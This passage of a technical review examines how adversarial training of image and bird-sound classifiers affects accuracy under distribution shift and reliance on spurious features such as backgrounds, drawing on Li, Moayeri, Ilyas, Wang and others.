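The score therefore covers more than natural shifts. Each model needed 80 separate tests, so Li and colleagues replaced AutoAttack with MM5, which is about 32 times as fast and gave similar results in their checks.

These are four of their CIFAR-10 results, at an l-infinity budget of 8/255:

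| Network and training | Clean accuracy, original images | Clean accuracy, shifted | Robust accuracy, original images | Robust accuracy, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, first on the original images | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| WideResNet-34-20, PGD with early stopping | 85.3% | 66.4% | 53.5% | 32.0% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.6% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-18, one-step training | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% |

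The shift removes about a fifth of each network's clean accuracy and about two fifths of its robust accuracy. Under attack, for example, the TRADES network correctly classifies more than half of the original test images but fewer than a third of the shifted ones.

The clean accuracies in this table don't show whether adversarial training helps on shifted data, because all four networks were trained on adversarial examples. They would need to be compared with the same networks after ordinary training.

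Across all the models, robust accuracy fell under these shifts by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 under l-infinity, 20 points for CIFAR-10 under l2 and 27 points for ImageNet under l-infinity. (The paper's introduction gives 18, 31 and 24 points, which also include attacks that differ in kind or size from those used in training.) ImageNet-A may account for part of the larger ImageNet drop, since many robust networks label few of its photographs correctly even without an attack.

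The loss of robustness varied widely between shifts, which the averages don't show. For CIFAR-10 under l-infinity attacks, robust accuracy fell by 38 points on renditions, 32 on low contrast and 30 on fog. Adversarial training had improved one network's accuracy on ImageNet's renditions, so a network can have relatively good clean accuracy on renditions even though its protection against attack largely fails there.

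Robust accuracy on the original images predicts robust accuracy on shifted images well, and the relationship is nearly linear. From the last network in the table above to the first, robust accuracy rises by 27.4 points on the original images and 19.1 points on the shifted images, or about 0.7 points on shifted images for each point on the originals.

Li and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns, because the best models lose the most points. But those models also start with higher robust accuracy. In the table, the top network keeps 63% of its robust accuracy and the bottom one keeps 58%, so the top network does slightly better proportionally. Progress on the standard test partly carries over to shifted data.

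Li and colleagues extend the linear trend for ImageNet and predict that existing methods can reach at most 43% robust accuracy on shifted data at a perturbation budget of 4/255. This prediction assumes that future models will follow the same trend, but a new kind of training might produce models that don't.

They looked for methods that do better than the line predicts. Extra data, data augmentation, larger networks and newer architectures had limited or no benefit by this standard, but a few variants of adversarial training looked more promising. Extra data can still raise robust accuracy on shifted images by raising it on the original ones, though the gain is rarely more than the line predicts.

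The standard test is also misleading for some models. One method, HAT, ranked 22nd on the original CIFAR-10 images, but its robust accuracy fell by 46 points when the images contained Gaussian noise, compared with an average fall of 9 points. A developer who expects noisy images should attack noisy test images before relying on a leaderboard.

### Bird recordings

The result for sound classification is more encouraging. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, trained networks on recordings made by pointing a microphone at a particular bird. They then tested the networks under a natural shift, using recordings from fixed microphones in the field, which pick up wind, distant birds and several species at once.

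The networks receive each five-second clip as a spectrogram, an image of how loud each pitch is over time. Heinrich and colleagues used two networks. ConvNeXt is a standard convolutional design, and AudioProtoPNet adds a final stage that compares parts of the clip with learned examples of each species.

They train with a version of TRADES that uses a single attack step and an l-infinity budget of 0.1, or a tenth of a standard deviation of the spectrogram values. They also use adversarial weight perturbation, which shifts the network's weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss before each update. The aim is to find weights for which small shifts raise the loss only a little.

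The score is mean average precision. For each species, it measures how consistently the network ranks clips that contain the species above clips that don't, and then averages over species. A perfect score is 1. The results on unaltered recordings were:

| Test recordings | ConvNeXt, ordinary | ConvNeXt, adversarial | AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | AudioProtoPNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Basin | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
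| Colombia and Costa Rica | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Hawaii | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| High Sierra Nevada | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| NIPS4Bplus | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Sapsucker Woods | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Sierra Nevada | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

In Taori and colleagues' terms, relative robustness is positive on average for both networks. Effective robustness is unknown because Heinrich and colleagues report no scores for test recordings like those used in training, so the training may have helped specifically with the shift or produced better bird classifiers in general.

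Heinrich and colleagues found that the gains tended to be larger where the test recordings differed more from the training recordings. The rank correlation was 0.43 for the method in the table and 0.75 for a variant described below. With only seven test sets, a correlation would need to be about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so this is only weak evidence of a relationship.

The size of the benefit also depends on the score. On average, the share of clips for which the network's top choice was correct rose only from 56% to 57% for ConvNeXt and from 54% to 57% for AudioProtoPNet. For ConvNeXt, it fell from 61% to 53% in the High Sierra Nevada and from 38% to 33% in Hawaii. Heinrich and colleagues trained each network five times but tested only the run with the lowest validation loss, so the results include no estimate of variation between runs.

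It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the adversarial examples. Heinrich and colleagues chose the budget using field recordings from an eighth site, the Powdermill Nature Reserve, which they left out of the averages. They tried budgets from 0.001 to 0.2, and even the smallest produced most of the gain. ConvNeXt scored 0.47 with ordinary training, 0.53 with a budget of 0.001 and 0.56 with a budget of 0.1.

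The variant, which crafts changes that disturb the network's internal representation of a clip rather than raise the loss, gives a stronger reason for doubt. At a budget of 0.001, this kind of attack had practically no effect on the ordinary ConvNeXt's score at Powdermill. Yet training with that budget raised the score from 0.47 to 0.54, as much as any larger budget did. Changes too weak to harm the network seem unlikely to explain such a gain. The weight perturbation, or another part of the method, may account for much of it, and a run with weight perturbation alone would help settle this.

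The adversarially trained networks were not very robust to attack, either. Heinrich and colleagues scored robustness as exp(1 − clean precision / precision under attack), which can be converted back into precision. On the Amazon recordings, a 10-step attack with a budget of 0.01 reduced AudioProtoPNet's precision from 0.25 to about 0.07 after ordinary training, and from 0.32 to about 0.13 after adversarial training. At a budget of 0.05, half the size used in training, the precision of both versions fell to about 0.05 or lower. Adversarial training therefore improved the network's results on unaltered field recordings but gave it almost no protection against changes as large as those it had trained on.

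## Why the training can reduce or increase reliance on spurious features

Adversarial training steers a classifier away from features that small changes can reverse. If those features are spurious, the classifier should do better on new data. But if they are reliable, the training can push the classifier towards spurious features that small changes can't reverse, such as the background of a photograph.

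### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, use "feature" for any number that can be calculated from an image, such as how furry the animal looks, and not only for a single pixel value. They scale each feature f to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and write the two labels as y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if

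the average over (x, y) of [ the minimum over changes δ within the budget of y × f(x + δ) ]

is also above zero. For example, if a faint texture has an average of 0.9 and an attacker can lower it by 1.5, the result is −0.6, so the texture is useful but non-robust. If the animal's outline has an average of 0.8 and the attacker can lower it by only 0.3, it is robust.

Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, because both lower the loss. To find out whether networks really learn useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong:

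1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
2. Use a targeted attack on an ordinary network to make a small change after which the network labels the image "cat".
3. Label the altered image "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

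In one version they chose each target at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that every dog became a cat, for example. Restricted ImageNet is a simplified version of ImageNet with fewer classes:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

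In the last row, the fixed rule always pairs the outline of a dog with the label "cat", so a network that learned outlines would get the test images wrong. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. To achieve higher accuracy, the network must have learned from the small changes made by the attack, which means that the attack altered patterns that also help to classify ordinary photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt each training image by starting from another image, chosen at random, and changing it until its internal features in an adversarially trained network matched those of the original. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a network with considerable robustness to attack, so vulnerability depends partly on the data.

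### Replies to the relabelling experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the attacks had also added weak robust features to the images. He trained a linear classifier on ten robust features alone. It scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images when trained on the random-target set and 6.81%, worse than guessing, when trained on the fixed-rule set. Leakage therefore explains part of the random-target result but not the fixed-rule one. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the accuracy for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 accuracy was 63.3%, so the leaked share is larger than he suggests.

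Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that come from flaws in the classifier rather than patterns in the data. These examples don't transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted in *Discussion and Author Responses* that such examples exist. They claimed only that useful non-robust features cause some of the vulnerability, so fixing the classifier's flaws would not remove all of it.

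More recently, Gorton and Lewis (2025) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that networks are vulnerable to attack because they represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. An attacker can change many overlapping features slightly, and the effects add up on the one that matters. In toy models that represented 100 features with 20 hidden units, adversarial training reduced the overlap. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelled images worked because attacks contain overlapping combinations of useful features, but their experiments don't test this. They also can't yet control the overlap in a full-sized network.

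### A robust feature can still be spurious

Robustness concerns how far an attacker can move a feature. Whether the feature is spurious depends on whether it still goes with the label in other data. Any combination is possible, as in these examples from a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds:

| | Small changes can't reverse it | Small changes can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Goes with the label everywhere | Overall shape of the bird | Faint markings on the feathers |
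| Goes with the label only in the training data | Lake or forest in the background | Faint noise from one photographer's camera |

Most photographs of waterbirds show water. To turn a lake into a forest, an attacker would have to change thousands of pixels by far more than 8/255. Changes of at most 8/255 per pixel might be enough to erase the markings that distinguish two similar birds. Adversarial training would then discourage the classifier from using the markings but not the lake. It would also discourage the classifier from using camera noise, and so make it more reliable with a new camera.

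### A two-feature example

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, separate core features, which determine the true label, from spurious ones. They study a linear model trained to bring its score close to a target y. For one input, the squared loss under the worst possible attack is

(|y − score| + epsilon × dual norm of the weights)².

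The first term is the error without an attack, and the second is the most that the attack can add to it.

Suppose y is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The bill, a core feature, is 0.1 for every waterbird and −0.1 for every landbird. The background is 1 for water and −1 for land, and it matches the bird in 95% of the training images. The attacker has an l-infinity budget of 0.3, so the dual norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

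Ordinary training gives the bill a weight of 10 and the background a weight of 0, which makes every score exactly right. Under attack, however, the loss is (0.3 × 10)², or 9. In adversarial training, each unit of weight on the bill lowers the error by at most 0.1 but adds 0.3 to the attack's effect, so the best weight for the bill is 0. The best weight for the background is 1, which brings the average worst-case loss down to 0.35. The accuracies of the two classifiers are:

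| Test images | Ordinary training (bill only) | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 95%, no attack | 100% | 95% |
| Background matches in 95%, attack | 0% | 95% |
| Background matches in 50%, no attack | 100% | 50% |
| Background matches in 50%, attack | 0% | 50% |

On test images like those in training, adversarial training appears to lower clean accuracy by 5 points and raise robust accuracy by 95 points. But when the background is no longer correlated with the bird, the adversarially trained classifier does no better than guessing.

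No linear classifier can meet both requirements. If the bill has a weight of 1, the background needs a weight above 0.29 to withstand attacks on images where the two match, but below 0.1 to classify mismatched images correctly.

With the scales swapped, so that the bill is ±1 and the background ±0.1, the adversarially trained classifier uses only the bill and scores 100% in all four rows. A classifier that had relied on both features would stop relying on the background.

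### Why the norm matters

Now let both features be ±1, with the bill always right and the background right 95% of the time. The budget is 0.5. One classifier puts a weight of 1 on the bill. The other puts 0.5 on each feature, so its score is 0 when the bird and the background disagree. Their average worst-case losses are:

| Attack | Bill only | Half on each |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| l2 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
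| l-infinity | 0.25 | 0.35 |

An l1 attacker has to divide the budget between the two features, so splitting the model's weight between them halves the attack's effect, which is worth the errors on mismatched images. An l-infinity attacker can move both features by the full 0.5 at once, so splitting the weight gives no protection and adds errors. Splitting the weight gives partial protection against an l2 attack.

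Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated linear model with two core features and three spurious ones. Under l1 and l2 training, the spurious features' share of the total squared weight rose with the attack budget. In further runs with l1 attacks and more features, the weights evened out until this share equalled the fraction of features that were spurious, which would be 60% for three out of five. Under l-infinity training, the model ignored the spurious features unless the researchers made them larger than the core features.

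When random noise was added to break the link between core and spurious features, performance always dropped more for a model trained on all the features than for one trained only on the core features.

### Experiments on photographs

To test the theory on real networks, Moayeri and colleagues compared ordinary networks with ten ResNet-18s and ten ResNet-50s that another team had adversarially trained on ImageNet. That team had trained half of them against l2 attacks and half against l-infinity attacks, at five budgets each. The comparison used two sets of images that combine an object from one photograph with the background of another.

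ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. One version of the test gives each object a background from another image of the same class, and a second version uses a background from a random class. The drop in accuracy from the first version to the second shows how much a network depends on the background. The relative drop was 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 18.9% for the ResNet-50 trained at the largest l2 budget.

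Waterbirds pastes birds onto land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images and half of the test images. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network on this dataset and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched birds. The table counts the adversarially trained networks that had a larger gap than the ordinary network:

| Test | l2-trained networks | l-infinity-trained networks |
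|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The l2 result is consistent, but the counts for l-infinity training are split almost evenly, so its effect depends on the network and the budget. Some l-infinity-trained networks with a larger design, WideResNet-50, seemed to rely less on backgrounds than the ordinary one did. Moayeri and colleagues say their theory doesn't explain this, because it covers only cases where a classifier ignores a spurious feature completely or relies on it more.

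They also added noise to either the object or the background to see which did more harm. On RIVAL10, a dataset with ten broad classes, both kinds of adversarial training made the networks less sensitive to the object relative to the background. On a test with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, only l2 training had this effect. They suggest that backgrounds are a weaker clue when there are many similar classes, so an l-infinity attacker can reverse them more easily. This would fit the theory, but nobody has measured the scale of a background feature directly.

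Moayeri and colleagues' evidence from ObjectNet, which has varied scenes, is less convincing. Adversarially trained networks kept a smaller fraction of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet than ordinary networks did, but about the same fraction on corrupted images. They conclude that adversarial training harms accuracy under a shift only when the shift breaks a spurious correlation. But ordinary networks with lower ImageNet accuracy also tend to keep a smaller fraction of it on new photographs, as Taori and colleagues' trend for ImageNetV2 implies, so comparing fractions doesn't properly control for differences in ImageNet accuracy. The corruption test also left out weather effects such as fog, which badly reduces the accuracy of adversarially trained networks even though it leaves objects in their usual backgrounds.

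Moayeri and colleagues also tested how a spurious feature affects robustness to attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 images by raising one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most images in five of the classes were tinted red, and most in the other five were tinted green. They then trained networks in the ordinary way. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images kept the same tints. The gain in robust accuracy was up to four times the gain in clean accuracy. A tint of 0.25 is about eight times the usual attack budget of 8/255, so a typical attacker could not reverse it. High robust accuracy can therefore come partly from a spurious feature, and the standard test would not reveal this because its images come from the same source as the training data.

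### When the training reduces the reliance

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, look for conditions under which l-infinity perturbations help. Their data have one core and one spurious feature. Within each class, each feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is positive for one class and negative for the other. The means range from 0.5 to 3 in size. Larger means make the classes easier to separate, so a feature with means of ±0.5 gives 69% accuracy by itself, while one with means of ±3 gives 99.9%.

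The analysis simplifies adversarial training into two stages. The first stage trains a linear classifier on clean data and uses it to craft one change of size 0.01 for every example. The second trains another classifier on the altered data. This is static augmentation without the clean examples, and it keeps the mathematics tractable because the attack is fixed. The analysis tests both classifiers on balanced data, in which the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time.

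With l-infinity changes and a moderate spurious correlation, the second classifier was more accurate on the balanced data over a wide range of means. With a strong correlation, accuracy rose if the core feature was more separable than the spurious one and fell if it was less separable. L2 changes did not consistently improve accuracy, and they also lowered it when a strongly correlated spurious feature was more separable than the core feature.

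A rough calculation suggests why. The l-infinity attack lowers both features by the same amount, so the feature with the smaller average loses a larger share of its value as a clue. The average for a spurious feature also depends on how often it is wrong. If its mean is 1 and it agrees with the label 70% of the time, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The table uses a change of 0.1 to make the effect easier to see:

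| Case | Core feature's average | Spurious feature's average |
|---|---|---|
| 70% agreement, both means 1 | 1.0 to 0.9 (−10%) | 0.4 to 0.3 (−25%) |
| 95% agreement, core mean 2, spurious mean 1 | 2.0 to 1.9 (−5%) | 0.9 to 0.8 (−11%) |
| 95% agreement, core mean 1, spurious mean 2 | 1.0 to 0.9 (−10%) | 1.8 to 1.7 (−6%) |

In the first two cases, the spurious feature loses more, so the second classifier should rely on it less. In the third, the core feature loses more. An l2 attack instead moves each feature in proportion to its weight, so both lose a similar share.

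Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with new changes at every training step and found the same patterns, so the two-stage method is a reasonable substitute for adversarial training in this setting. They show the accuracy differences only as heat maps, without stating values in the text. The differences are probably small, since a change of 0.01 is a hundredth of a standard deviation.

The larger limitation is that every experiment used synthetic data with two features and a linear classifier. In a photograph, nobody knows how to measure the separability of "bird" and "background", and the two may share pixels, as when a colour cast covers the whole image. The theory might explain why some of Moayeri and colleagues' l-infinity networks relied less on backgrounds, but Wang and colleagues did not test it on images.

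### What follows for I-FGSM and JSMA

I-FGSM works under an l-infinity budget, so these results apply to it fairly directly. Training on I-FGSM examples should reduce reliance on a spurious feature that the budget can reverse more easily than the core features, and increase it when the core features are easier to reverse. A smaller budget lowers the risk of an increase because it erases fewer core features. A developer can check for a change in reliance by testing the network on images with swapped backgrounds, or on groups in which the suspected correlation fails, before and after adversarial training. Robust accuracy on the standard test set can't replace this check, as the tinted images show.

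The evidence for JSMA is only indirect, because neither Moayeri and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues trained on JSMA examples. The closest result is Moayeri and colleagues' on l1 training. Both l1 attacks and JSMA tend to make large changes to a few features, and a classifier can weaken both by spreading its weight over many features, including spurious ones. But an l1 budget limits how far each feature can move, while JSMA's l0 budget does not. Moayeri and colleagues also tested l1 training only in the linear model, and Wang and colleagues did not test it.

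With JSMA, the area that a feature covers may matter more than its scale. An attacker who can change only 20 pixels can't remove a lake that fills thousands, but might be able to disguise a bird's small bill. Training on such attacks could then increase reliance on the background, as I-FGSM training can. But it may reduce reliance on a small, bright mark. Moayeri and colleagues mention pneumonia detectors that relied on markers specific to one hospital. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 would barely dim a white marker on a dark X-ray, but JSMA could black out part of it, so a network might learn to ignore the marker with JSMA training but not with I-FGSM training. Testing this would require training the same network against each kind of attack and comparing the results on X-rays from a hospital that uses different markers.
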